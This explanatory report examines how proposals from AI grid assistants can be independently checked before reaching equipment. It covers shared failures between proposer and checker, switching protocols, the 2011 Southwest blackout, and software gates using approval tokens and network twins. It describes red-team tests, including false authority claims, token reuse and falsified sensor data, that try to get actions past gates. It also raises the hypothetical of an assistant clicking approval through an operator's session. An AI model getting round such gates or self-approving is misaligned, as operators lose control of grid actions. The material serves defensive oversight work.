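Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as a success. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of all failures by single programs, and voting is good at suppressing an outlier like that. It did much less to reduce failures from the mistake that programs shared. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and groups of three failed 419 times.

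Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. A company that wants one AI to check another's grid proposals therefore has reason to use a different model for the check, and to limit how much it relies on that check.

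Each program in these experiments solved the whole problem from scratch. A control-room checker would start from a finished proposal, and none of the experiments tested a checker of that kind. Starting from a proposal can make the job easier, because testing a switching plan takes less work than finding one, but it can also make the checker worse, because a person who has seen a plausible answer may stop looking for another. The studies show that independence is a bad default assumption, but they don't provide a value for the shared fraction on a grid.

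Measuring that value directly would be difficult. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need, because joint failures are so rare that a test would have to run impractically long to observe enough of them. In a control room, joint failures are also hard to identify, because when the checker accepts a wrong proposal, the log shows an ordinary approval. Unless the consequences are obvious, the company may never count it as an error.

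### How process plants separate control from safety

Chemical plants and oil refineries have dealt with this problem for decades. A basic process control system runs the plant by adjusting flows, temperatures and pressures. A separate safety instrumented system monitors for dangerous conditions and shuts down ("trips") equipment when they occur. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards, IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industry.

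The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires a control system that doesn't meet the standard to be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system. Designers must also assess common-cause failures between the layers of protection, considering how independent, diverse and physically separate the layers are. In one example from the standard, the same material that plugs a sensor could also plug a relief valve.

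The ordinary control system can count as a layer of protection, but only a weak one. Under the current rules, designers may assume that it reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most. Ed Marszal, who sits on a committee that works on the standard, said on a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis that one reason for this limit is that the control system may have caused the dangerous event.

Marszal's main example is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. Suppose one flow sensor serves both the control system and the safety system, and it gets stuck at a high reading. The control system closes the valve to reduce the flow, even though it was never too high. The safety system leaves the burner on because the reading shows plenty of flow. A second processor running perfect safety software wouldn't help, because it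 would get the same false reading.

Shutting down a heater unnecessarily is the equivalent of a wrong rejection. The furnace then has to be cleared of gas and relit, which takes time and can ruin the product. Some companies therefore delay the full trip and have the control system turn the flame down to a minimum first. The IEC requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips, and a safety system that exceeds this rate doesn't meet its specification.

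*Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group called the 61508 Association, describes four degrees of separation between control and safety systems. "Air-gapped" systems share nothing and often come from different suppliers. "Interfaced" systems add a data link. "Integrated" systems have separate processors on a common network, sometimes with one engineering workstation for both. "Common" systems run control and safety in the same processor. The Association says combining the two may have advantages in some circumstances but may require significant extra technical and organisational measures. It warns in particular about having the same team engineer and maintain both, which can reintroduce shared mistakes that separate hardware was meant to prevent.

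IEC allows combined systems but makes them hard to justify. Any hardware or software that could harm a safety function counts as part of the safety system and has to meet its strictest requirements. Separation therefore also saves work, because engineers can change the control system often without having to prove each time that the safety system is still safe. With separation, a grid company could similarly update its AI assistant every month without recertifying whatever checks the assistant's proposals.

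IEC is still revising how it treats common causes. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 on the third edition of IEC 61508-2, which introduces requirements on common causes in an annex (IEC, 2026).

Process industry practice supports independent checking, but it isn't a precedent for approving each action. A plant's safety system monitors the plant and intervenes if something goes wrong, rather than approving or rejecting the control system's commands. The closest equivalent on a grid is a protective relay. Process plants can also usually be made safe by shutting them down. If a grid operator refuses every proposal for the overloaded line, the line stays overloaded, and tripping it could overload others. Refusal is therefore riskier on a grid than in most plants, and the checker needs to be good at recognising sound proposals as well as bad ones.

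*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing that draws on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer at NERC, and on a working group of equipment suppliers, describes how engineers handled industrial control devices whose code was too complex to verify. For some extremely high-impact systems, they wrapped the device in a simpler one that they could test completely and that kept the complex device within set limits. A grid company could do the same with a language model by placing a short program between the model and the equipment to reject any change above a fixed size. This program is unlikely to share the model's reasoning errors, but if both use the same data, errors in that data can affect both.

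The briefing also argues that generative AI must not control high-consequence systems autonomously, and that a human "command broker" should make the final decision. Its main reason is that such models can give different answers to the same input. That makes them hard to test, but consistency alone would not make them safe. A program that always gives the same wrong value for $s$ still overloads the line.

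### The case for a single controller

Separating the stages can make each one less reliable. An assistant's developers may tolerate more errors because they expect an operator to catch them, while the operator approves quickly because the assistant is usually right. After a failure, each can blame the other. In the invented example, the proposer's error rate would have to rise from 2% to more than 7% before the separated system let through more errors than an unchecked proposer at 2%. But a much smaller increase could reduce the benefit enough that it no longer justified the delay.

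Extra stages also add parts that can break. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can lower a system's overall reliability just by adding components. If an approval server is down for one hour in every 200, it blocks good actions as well as bad ones during that hour. An approval can also reach the plants late, so that they act on it after the grid has changed.

A more serious objection is that nobody may understand the whole situation. In the overloaded line example, the system operator, the transmission company and the plant operator each know things that the others don't, and the assistant holds the calculation behind the move. Each party can make a reasonable decision about its own part, yet the combined result can be wrong. For example, the system operator may approve the generation move just as the transmission company puts the tripped line back into service, leaving two plants running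 expensively for no reason.

An integrated controller could avoid some of this by acting in small steps and measuring the result. Suppose it moves 20 megawatts and the flow drops by only 15. It can then calculate that $s$ is 0.75 and that it needs to move about 107 megawatts in total to bring the line down to 500. This corrects the error that the operator missed and the shared network model did not reveal. A separated system could do this too, but it would need either a new approval for each correction or advance authorisation for a range of moves.

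Equipment makers also defend integration. ABB, which sells a combined control and safety system for hazardous plants, says its design keeps the two functions separate within one architecture. ABB has an obvious interest in the claim, but the general point is reasonable. Two functions can share a box and still be independent in the ways that matter, and using separate boxes does not guarantee independence, because both may rely on the same sensor.

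A single controller would be safer only if its errors cost less than the separated system's total cost, which includes missed errors, rejected good proposals and delay. With the earlier numbers and a three-minute approval, that total is about $3,200 per proposal. A single controller would do better if fewer than 1.6% of its actions were wrong, which is only slightly below the original proposer's error rate. If a wrong action costs $10 million, the controller's error rate would have to be below about 0.58%.

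The controller would also need to detect its mistakes in time to reverse them. Moving generation in small steps meets this condition if the meter on the line is accurate. Opening breaker K is harder to undo, because the resulting flows may trip other lines before the controller can close the breaker again. The controller would also need accurate information about field crews, and the grid would need protective relays that the controller couldn't disable. Someone would have to be responsible for the controller and understand it well enough to know when to turn it off.

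A company could gather some of the evidence by running the controller for a year without connecting it to any equipment and comparing its choices with what operators did. This trial would give a fair estimate of the controller's error rate on ordinary days, but would reveal much less about rare disturbances. It also couldn't show how well the controller learns from its own small steps, because none of its choices would be carried out.

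## How an approved command reaches the equipment

Suppose the system operator wants relief sooner than the two power plants can provide it, and approves opening breaker K. Because the transmission company operates K, the instruction goes by phone to that company's control room, then through its SCADA system to a computer in the substation, and from there to the breaker.

### The switching order and the phone call

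A switching order is a numbered list of operations to perform in sequence on named pieces of equipment. The sequence matters because a disconnect switch, which opens a visible gap in a circuit so that people can work on it, usually can't interrupt heavy current. The breaker therefore has to open first. For K alone, the order may have three lines: check that K is closed, open it, and check that it has opened. If a crew will then work on K, the order continues with the disconnects on either side, warning tags and ground connections. Companies prepare long orders in advance, but an operator with an overloaded line may have to write a short one on the spot.

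The system operator then phones the transmission company and gives the instruction. The recipient repeats it, and the operator confirms that the repetition is correct. If it is wrong, the operator gives the instruction again. If nobody answers or the recipient doesn't understand, the operator has to try something else. The industry calls this exchange three-part communication, and NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002, 2017) covers it.

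The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, accepted COM-002 in April 2015. FERC (2015) noted that both the person giving an instruction and the person receiving it must use the three parts. Companies must also train their staff in the protocol and assess every year how well they follow it, according to FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards*. The protocol is the same in an emergency, but NERC's *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification* explains that enforcement differs. In an emergency, a single instruction without the exchange can be a violation.

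Some in the industry objected to this strictness. One commenter told NERC (2013) that having to label an instruction as a directive and have it repeated back could make a shaky situation worse. For breaker K, the exchange takes a few seconds out of 15 minutes. The objection would be stronger if an operator had to instruct ten companies in two minutes.

Three-part communication catches mishearing, but if a caller means K and reads J off the screen, the recipient will repeat "J" and the caller will confirm it. A recording at least shows afterwards whether the instruction was wrong or someone carried it out incorrectly. *Communications*, part of the switching manual of Snohomish PUD, a public utility in Washington State, makes radio the main channel for switching, with the telephone as a backup, and requires recordings of both.

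### When the recipient may refuse

The transmission company's operator can't refuse to open K just because it seems like a poor choice. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, TOP-001, the operator can refuse only if opening K is physically impossible or would conflict with safety, equipment or legal requirements. For example, K may have lost the gas that lets it interrupt current, or a crew may be working beside its mechanism. If the operator is worried that opening K would overload a smaller line nearby, the refusal would have to be based on that line's rating, which is arguably an equipment requirement.

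A recipient who can't comply must inform whoever gave the instruction. The company must also be able to produce evidence later, such as a log or voice recording, along with a copy of the requirement it relied on. These rules allow refusal but require a record of it, which should discourage frivolous refusals and may also discourage some justified ones.

TOP-001 sets no deadline for reporting a refusal, and on the overloaded line a late one could be costly. Suppose the two plants can each change their output by 10 megawatts a minute. If the transmission company refuses to open K, bringing the line down from 580 to 500 megawatts by moving generation takes

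$$t = \frac{580 - 500}{0.9 \times 10} \approx 8.9 \text{ minutes}$$

The system operator therefore has to hear about the refusal within about six minutes of the first line's trip, or the plants can't finish in time.

The duty to obey also depends on who is calling. A transmission operator must follow instructions from its balancing authority, which matches supply and demand in the area. NERC applies the same terms to instructions from the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region. A neighbouring transmission operator can only ask for help. The operator receiving the request must help if it can, provided the neighbour has already started its own comparable emergency procedures.

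### Select-before-operate in DNP3

After accepting the instruction, the transmission company's operator clicks on K in the SCADA display. The messages that follow often use DNP3, a protocol that electric and water companies use to exchange data and commands with remote sites. *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (DNP Users Group, 2005) calls the control centre's computer the "master" and the substation's computer the "outstation". The outstation numbers its controllable outputs, so a command contains an address and a number rather than the name "K". The company's engineers have entered a table that links K to, say, output 7.

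With a direct-operate command, one message is enough to trip the breaker. Select-before-operate takes two:

1. The master sends a select message for output 7 with the operation "trip". The outstation arms that output but doesn't activate it.
2. The outstation sends back a copy of the request, and the master compares it with what it sent.
3. If they match, the master sends an operate message with the same content.
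4. The outstation checks that the operate message matches the selection and has arrived in time, and then energises the coil that releases K's mechanism.

*DNP Ethernet Protocol Settings*, from the manual for a protective relay, gives the time limit between the select and operate messages as 10 seconds. If the operate message arrives later, it gets a time-out code and the operator has to start again. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) explains that while a selection is pending, the company's SCADA software holds back its routine requests for data from that site, because DNP3 requires the next message to be the operate. Readings from the site therefore stop updating while the operator hesitates.

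The two steps give the operator a chance to notice a wrong device. If the operator clicks on J by mistake, the display shows J as selected before anything moves. This check works only if someone looks at the display between the two messages, and software can remove that pause. Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3* lists a single scripted function that issues the select and the operate together. An AI assistant with access to such a function could complete both steps without anyone looking, so select-before-operate shouldn't count as even one approval.

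Electrical noise can corrupt a message on its way to the substation. To detect this, DNP3 adds two check bytes to every 16 bytes of data. A block scrambled at random has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of passing the check, and smaller errors are even less likely to pass. The protocol's claimed rating is that at least six bits would have to flip before a receiver could accept a corrupted message as valid. The DNP Users Group's *DNP3 Specification* (2002) reports that critics dispute this figure because gaps between bytes could let in noise that looks like data, but it replies that years of use in hundreds of systems have shown the protocol to be reliable enough. With select-before-operate, a corrupted selection would also have to pass a comparison with the original request.

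The time limit prevents an operator from acting on an old selection. If the operator selects K and sends the operate message five minutes later, the outstation will reject it. But the timer starts at selection, not at approval. If the system operator approved opening K nine minutes ago and the grid has changed since, a new selection followed promptly by an operate message will still pass every check. Preventing this requires software that ties the command to an approval with its own expiry time.

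The exchange also doesn't test whether a command is safe to carry out, so a command to open K would get through even if that overloaded another line. Errors in the company's own table get through too. Suppose engineers rebuild the substation so that output 7 now trips J, but the table still lists it as K. The operator selects K, the display shows K, the copy matches, and J opens. The company can prevent this only by testing each output against the actual breaker whenever the table or the wiring changes.

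These checks guard against mistakes and noise rather than attacks, which require separate protection such as authentication.

### What the enhanced form adds

IEC 61850, an international standard for communication in substations, also offers direct and select-before-operate control, each with "normal" or "enhanced" security. The term "enhanced security" is misleading because the enhancement is unrelated to cybersecurity. NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) suggests "control with confirmed feedback" as a better name.

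In the normal form, the selection identifies only the device. The enhanced form uses a SelectWithValue message, which also contains the intended operation, a sequence number and the time. According to NettedAutomation's *IEC 61850 Control Model* (2013), the device can use these to reject a selection that is too old, or to reject a forbidden operation before anyone sends the operate message. Once one control computer has selected K, no other can operate it until that selection ends. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* specifies that requests from other computers get a negative response. This prevents the control centre and an engineer at the substation's own computer from sending K conflicting commands.

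The enhanced form also requires the device to report how the operation ended. *Line differential protection RED650 2.2 IEC*, another relay manual, shows the full sequence for closing a breaker. The relay first reserves the breaker, so that other switching can't interfere, and confirms the selection. When the operate command arrives, the relay acknowledges it and the breaker starts to move. The reported position changes to 00 ("between positions") and then to 10 ("closed"). The relay then sends a termination message and releases the reservation. K is opening, so its final position would be 01.

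If the breaker sticks, the termination message is negative. The device in *IEC 61850 Protocol* waits 30 seconds for the operation to finish before it reports failure. DNP3's ordinary reply is much weaker evidence that the breaker has moved, because its success code means only that the outstation has accepted, started or queued the request. An operator using DNP3 therefore has to wait for a separate reading of K's position.

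Even an accurate breaker position leaves out information the operator needs. In one breaker design that NettedAutomation describes, a spring drives the contacts and has to recharge after the breaker opens. The display shows the breaker as open at once, but the termination message comes only when the spring is ready. Until then the breaker doesn't accept another command, so the operator can't immediately close it again. The operator also has to check the meter on the overloaded line.

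### Interlocks and lockout

An interlock is a mechanical part, circuit or software rule that prevents an operation while other equipment is in the wrong position. A typical one keeps a disconnect switch closed while current can flow through it, and another keeps a grounding switch open while the line is live. Similarly, a synch-check relay blocks a command to close a breaker if the voltage wave on one side is too far ahead of the wave on the other, because closing the breaker then can damage generators or destabilise the grid. The relay measures this difference as an angle and compares it with a set limit.

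When a device rejects a command, it can send a reason. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model error codes* lists "Position-reached", for a breaker that is already in the commanded position, and "Blocked-by-switching-hierarchy", which can mean that someone at the substation has taken local control. An AI assistant should receive these reasons too. Otherwise it may keep proposing the rejected command while the operator looks for an alternative.

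Interlocks act on local conditions. K's interlock can check whether K is ready to open, but not whether the grid can operate without it. An interlock therefore can't replace approval, which requires considering the effects on the rest of the network.

Lockout protects people working on equipment. Someone in a control room many miles away could close a breaker that workers have opened, so they also open the disconnects, switch the breaker to local control to block remote commands, and attach locks or "do not operate" tags. They test that the equipment is dead and then connect it to the earth with temporary cables called grounds. FERC and NERC (2012), in their inquiry into a 2011 blackout, explain that if someone energises the equipment by accident, grounds limit the voltage where people are working and give the current a path that makes protective devices trip.

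A lockout has to take priority over any approval from a control room. If the assistant's data omit lockout tags, it might recommend closing a breaker that a crew has locked open, and the system operator, using the same data, might approve. The command fails because the breaker is in local control, so the mistake only wastes a few minutes, but without the lockout it could kill someone.

### Why generator targets are different

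If the operator had chosen the generation move, each plant would have received a target output, known as a setpoint, instead of an open or close command. DNP3 can send setpoints with the same two-step sequence, but the physical change is much slower. At 10 megawatts a minute, the plants take ten minutes to move 100 megawatts, whereas a breaker's contacts part and interrupt the current in a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to stop the operation halfway.

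After five minutes the plants have moved 50, and the line is carrying 535. If the tripped line comes back into service then, the operator can return the plants to their old targets, wasting some fuel. The operator also has time to notice mistakes. If someone typed 10 instead of 100, the flow would level off at 571 after a minute, and the operator could send a corrected target with most of the 15 minutes left.

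Reversing a breaker operation takes a second command, which a synch-check relay may block. A change in generator output can also be slow to reverse, because a plant that has shut down completely may need 10 or 20 minutes to restart. But an operator can reasonably approve a modest change in output with less checking than a switching operation, provided that someone watches the meter while the plants adjust.

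### The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011

In 2011, a technician in Arizona made a mistake while carrying out a correct switching order, and about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California lost power. At the North Gila substation, protective equipment had automatically bypassed a bank of series capacitors, which let a long line carry more power. The utility, Arizona Public Service, sent the technician to isolate the bank. He had switched capacitor banks about a dozen times before.

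According to FERC and NERC, the control-room operator and the technician first checked that they had the same order. The operator read out steps 6 to 16, the technician repeated each one, and the operator confirmed that the technician had understood it. The technician then completed step 6, which included tagging the capacitor breaker. But he was also trying to find a crew to help him hang grounds for a later step, and he wrote the completion time on the line for step 8. When he looked at the sheet again several minutes later, he went on to step 9.

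Step 8 was to close a switch that would carry the current around the capacitors. Because he had skipped it, the disconnect he cranked open in step 9 was still carrying load, and an arc formed across the gap. He couldn't get the gearing to reverse, so he stayed under the arcing 500-kilovolt line and kept cranking to break the arc. At 15:27:39 the arcs on two of the line's phases touched, and protective relays tripped the line in 43 milliseconds.

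The repeat-back had worked as intended by showing that the technician understood eleven steps before he started, but it was no help in tracking which step he had reached. If the operator had released one step at a time and waited for a report after each, the technician would have heard "step 7" next. That method is slower and ties up the operator, but it would have been worth it here. An interlock that kept the disconnect shut until the bypass switch had closed would also have stopped him.

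The power that the line had been carrying moved to other routes, and over the next 11 minutes they failed one after another.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500-kilovolt line trips while carrying 1,391 megawatts. |
| 15:28:16 | Two overloaded transformers at Coachella Valley, California, trip within a second of each other. |
| 15:32:10 | A third transformer trips. Local voltage collapses, and 444 megawatts of demand lose supply in about a minute and a half. |
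| 15:35:40 | Transformers serving the Yuma area begin to trip. |
| 15:37:55 | Another line trips, and the current on the lines into San Diego from the north rises to 8,400 amps. |
| 15:37:58 | An automatic scheme disconnects generators in Mexico, which raises the current to about 9,500 amps. |
| 15:38:21 | A second automatic scheme, set to act above 8,000 amps, cuts San Diego off from the north. |
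| 15:38:38 | San Diego, Yuma and the Baja California system are all without power. |

The first automatic scheme made matters worse by shutting down generators. In the inquiry's simulation, if it had disconnected only the overloaded line, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amps and San Diego would probably have kept its power. The second scheme had never operated before, and nobody had studied its effect on neighbouring systems.

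Operators also received poor information about the state of the equipment. Arizona Public Service told CAISO and the regional reliability coordinator that the line would soon be back. But the angle across the open line exceeded the synch-check relay's 60-degree limit for closing, and there wasn't enough generation available to reduce the angle. The utility's operators couldn't yet see it on their displays. The coordinator expected the line back within five or ten minutes and issued no directives, but the line didn't return until 16:51. The meters on the Coachella Valley transformers had gone past the top of their scale three seconds after the first trip, so nobody had an accurate reading of the overload.

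The skipped step set off the blackout, but FERC and NERC attribute its spread mainly to poor planning and to operators' limited view of the grid. The same line had tripped two months earlier without causing a cascade, and under the single-loss rule the grid should have survived losing it again. Arizona Public Service relied on seasonal and annual studies, and its operating manual didn't account for several power plants that were out for maintenance that day. The utility therefore had no up-to-date calculation of how a mistake at North Gila might affect the grid.

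WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, reports in *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* that the inquiry made 27 recommendations. The main ones would help the grid survive a mistake like this one. FERC and NERC called on transmission operators to study each day in advance and share the results with their neighbours. They wanted network models to include neighbouring systems and the lower-voltage equipment that had failed first, and companies to study how their automatic schemes affect one another. The inquiry also found a lack of effective tools and instructions for reclosing a line when the angle across it is large.

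FERC and NERC also recommended that companies review their transformer relay settings. The Coachella Valley relays were set to trip at 127% of the transformers' normal rating, and losing the line pushed the load to 130%. The inquiry suggested at least 150% as a guideline. At that setting, the relays would not have tripped when they did, and operators would have had more than 40 seconds to respond.

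## Software that holds an AI proposal until it is checked and approved

A gate is software outside the AI system that blocks a proposed action unless set conditions are met, such as a valid approval or a calculation that shows every line within its limits. It can establish two things that no check between a control room and a breaker establishes: that someone approved the command, and that the grid can withstand it.

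*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) puts the checking inside the AI system instead. A language-model planner proposes switching operations, battery use or cuts to customers' demand. An executor applies the plan to a copy of the network, and a validator runs a power-flow calculation to check whether the plan fixed the original problems without causing new ones. If it didn't, the system restores the copy and plans again. With four of the six language models tested, Grid-Agent fixed every problem in every test scenario. With the other two, both small models, it succeeded in 63% and 44% of scenarios.

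A validator like this helps filter out bad plans early. But nobody outside Grid-Agent can refuse a plan, and the design has no step for human approval. An update to the agents could also weaken the check without anyone noticing. Undoing a bad plan is easy only on a copy of the grid, because on a real grid customers would already have lost power.

Only some of an assistant's actions need to be held for checks or approval. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, distinguish "read" tools, which fetch or calculate information, from "write" tools, which change something, for example by sending a control command. They recommend safeguards such as simulation, rule checks or human approval for write tools.

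### Approval tokens

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a gate that enforces human approval. Their assistant answers operators' questions using a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. A request goes through these steps:

1. The language model outputs the name of a tool and the settings to use. It can't run the tool itself.
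2. The gate checks that the tool is one of nine permitted tools and that the settings are valid.
3. If the tool needs approval, the gate suspends the request and creates a token, which is a code that works only once. The gate ties the token to the user, the session, the tool and the exact settings.
4. The operator sees the proposed action on a dashboard and clicks to approve it. A message in the chat doesn't count as approval.
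5. The gate checks the token, marks it as used and runs the tool with the approved settings. It refuses a token that someone has already used or that has expired, which by default happens after 300 seconds.
6. The log records the approval and the completed action as separate events.

Tying the token to exact settings prevents an approval from covering a different action. If the operator changes a 100-megawatt move to 85 megawatts, the token no longer matches, and the edited plan has to go through the gate again. Select-before-operate similarly compares two messages, but it has no record of a person's decision.

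Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 test tasks and ran each one three times with each of four language models, 1,416 runs in total. Some tasks were attempts to get past the gate, for instance by falsely claiming authority or reusing a spent token. No action that needed approval went ahead without it in any run. With no failures in that many runs, the failure rate on tasks like these is probably below about 0.2%.

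They also removed the gate and let one of the models use the tools directly. All 45 runs that should have required approval then executed without it. The protection therefore came from the gate, so a company could switch models without losing it. The result doesn't show that the model would bypass an approval step, since none remained for it to use. The gate added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the language model took nearly two seconds.

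Of the three gated tools, one simulated the loss of lines and two started forecasts. None of them moved field equipment. A test script stood in for the operator and approved what the assistant proposed. The experiment therefore tested whether the gate waits for approval, but not whether a person would approve the right proposals.

A token can protect a proposal from changes even when the proposal is wrong. In a separate set of 590 runs, three proposals contained only one line when the task required two. The gate held each proposal exactly as the model had written it, so only an attentive operator could have noticed the missing line.

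The gate also inserts every figure in the assistant's answers directly from the grid software, so the model can't invent one. Without the gate, the software's results supported the numbers in only 39% of answers. But the model sometimes selected the wrong data. In one case, it answered a question about forecast demand with forecast generation. The figure was genuine and labeled, but an operator in a hurry could still have misread it.

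The tests assumed that nobody had tampered with the gate. In a real control room, the assistant must also be unable to press the approval button. That could be hard to guarantee if the assistant can use the operator's browser session, because the gate would record the assistant's click as the operator's.

Even a genuine approval can become out of date before the approved change is made. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software agents that change a database. In 36 test episodes, another program altered the data after a gate's last check but before the agent's change. Every gate that relied only on earlier checks by language models let through the same 12 unsafe changes. A gate that tested the full safety condition as part of the database change let through none in all 216 episodes.

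An operator can't freeze a grid the way a database briefly locks its records, so the best a grid gate can do is take new measurements just before it releases a command. Zheng and colleagues recommend cancelling an approval whenever the evidence behind it changes. Grid measurements change constantly, so the gate needs a tolerance, or it would cancel every approval within seconds. For the overloaded line, the proposed move lowers the flow by 90 megawatts, so it works only if the starting flow is 590 or less. If the flow rises from 580 to 595 while the operator is deciding, the move would leave 505 megawatts on the line, which is 5 too many, and the gate should cancel the token even if it has minutes left before it expires.

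The token also has to last until the equipment moves. In the Greek system, the operator's click ran the tool immediately, but a click approving the opening of breaker K only starts a phone call to the transmission company. That company's gate would need its own copy of the approval and its expiry time. Otherwise, the token would protect only the steps taken in the first control room.

### Testing an action on a network twin

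TwinGridShield checks the physics of a proposed action before releasing it. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, limits the AI to four kinds of command, which are changing a generator's output, opening a line, cutting some customers' demand and doing nothing. The gate applies each proposal to a network twin and releases it only if the result stays within set limits. The release rule is

$$G(x,a) = \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is well formed}] \times \mathbf{1}[\hat{f}(x,a) \in S]$$

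where $x$ is the estimated state of the grid, $a$ is the proposed action, and $\hat{f}(x,a)$ is the state that the twin predicts afterwards. $S$ is the set of acceptable states, in which the grid stays connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and the cuts to demand don't exceed a maximum. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is false, so the gate releases the command only when both are true.

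Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside $S$ if every command goes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the twin predicts the relevant quantities exactly. A company can meet the first two conditions with good engineering. The third is never quite true, and the proof does not cover what happens when the twin is slightly wrong.

The tests used a standard model grid with 14 connection points and 20 branches. Rafy used a random generator, not a language model, to make the proposals. In 500 trials representing an attack, Rafy set the generator to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time. It produced 421 unsafe proposals, and TwinGridShield released none of them. A check of the command's format released all 421 because they were well formed, and a filter that looked for suspicious wording released 210.

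The gate released no unsafe actions in 500 trials, but this is limited evidence of safety because Rafy used the same network model to run the gate and to decide which actions were unsafe. Any other result would have meant a bug in the program. As Rafy acknowledges, the test verifies that the software follows its own rule.

Rafy then made the simulated grid differ from the gate's model. When demand at each point was up to 20% above or below the modelled value, the gate accepted 5.63% of unsafe actions. When the real line ratings were 20% below the modelled ones, it accepted 30.09%. With a rating error of 5%, it accepted about 10%. Demand errors can partly cancel out, but lower ratings make every line easier to overload.

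Suppose hot weather has reduced the overloaded line's true rating from 500 megawatts to 450, but nobody has updated the twin. The gate predicts a flow of 490 megawatts after the move and releases it because that is below 500. The line is then still 40 megawatts over its limit. A 10% safety margin would have stopped the move, but it would also block the same move on a cool day, when the line could carry 490 megawatts.

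Rafy's list of limits omits voltage and the single-loss rule, which operators care about. Opening breaker K could therefore pass the check because every line would be within its rating, even if losing one more line would then cause a cascade. A real gate would also have to run contingency analysis on the predicted state.

TwinGridShield also tests one action at a time. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *A-CPES*, a conceptual paper without experiments, that a plan can pass through an unsafe state before ending in a safe one. For example, a plan might put the tripped line back into service and then open K. If the operator opens K first, the grid briefly has neither path. The gate should therefore test the state after every step, and the operator should release the steps in the order tested.

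### When the gate and the AI share false data

Twin-based gates are most vulnerable to shared-evidence failure, in which the same false data mislead both the proposer and the checker. The earlier common-cause calculation used an invented figure for how often this happens. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated this failure on a distribution grid, the lower-voltage network that delivers power to homes and businesses.

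The simulated grid has 26 solar installations. Too much solar power can push voltage above the permitted 105% of normal, so the operator limits how much each installation may export. The AI receives requests to relax these limits, and a gate approves or rejects each one. Xia gave the AI and the gate only an estimate of the grid's true state, based on meter readings, forecasts and equipment records.

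Xia deliberately made the requests difficult. In all 1,654 cases, the request would bring the highest voltage close to the limit. Unsafe requests would push it over the limit by up to 1.5% of normal voltage, and safe ones would leave it no more than 1% below.

With accurate data, a conventional gate that combined a twin with tests for bad measurements approved only 3% of unsafe requests and rejected only 3% of safe ones. Xia then falsified the data from the solar installations, keeping the readings consistent enough to pass those tests. The same gate now approved 95% of unsafe requests because its calculations, though correct, were based on false data.

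Xia compared several ways to fix this. The middle column covers unsafe requests under false data, and the last column covers safe requests with accurate data.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Ask the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
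| Compare independent meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recheck the limit using independent meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Same, with a small trial change first | 3.1% | 22% |

Safety margins performed badly because an attacker who knows the margin can allow for it. Querying the solar installations again was useless because the false readings had come through the same channel. Customers' smart meters provided independent readings, but the value of those readings depended on how the gate used them.

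Suppose the false data put the voltage at one house at 103.4% of normal, and the twin predicts that the request will raise it by 1.5 points. The result is 104.9%, just under the limit. The smart meter at the house reads 103.8%. A gate that compares the two figures sees a gap of 0.4 points, which could easily be ordinary meter error, and raises no alarm. Xia's gate instead starts from the meter reading and tests whether

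$$y_j + \Delta \hat{v}_j \leq V_{\max}$$

where $y_j$ is the voltage at meter $j$, $\Delta \hat{v}_j$ is the predicted rise there, and $V_{\max}$ is the limit. Here the sum is 105.3%, so the gate rejects the request.

Xia also tried feeding the same four meter readings into the state estimator. With both methods tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests, the estimator-based gate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct recheck. The estimator fits its estimate to all the readings, so four accurate ones moved it only about a sixth of the way back to the true values. Giving all the solar data much less weight reduced the share of unsafe requests approved to about 10%, but this requires the company to know in advance which data to distrust.

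The direct recheck also caused the full gate to reject 22% of safe requests. Most of these were very close to the limit, where a small meter error can change the answer. Xia notes that the gate almost never rejects requests further from the limit, so a company could use it only for requests near the limit. Going from four meters to sixteen cut unsafe approvals from 3% to 0.2%, but raised rejections of safe requests to 37%, because each extra meter is another chance for an error to cause a rejection.

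Xia then tested attacks designed for each gate, which at first got 87% of unsafe requests past the new one. The new gate read voltages from independent meters, but its prediction of the voltage rise still depended partly on data from the solar installations. Xia changed the prediction to start from the operator's export limits, which an attacker couldn't falsify. After this change, the attacks got 20% of unsafe requests approved, compared with 78% for the gate that fed the readings into the estimator. The 3.1% figure therefore applies only to an attacker who hasn't prepared for this gate.

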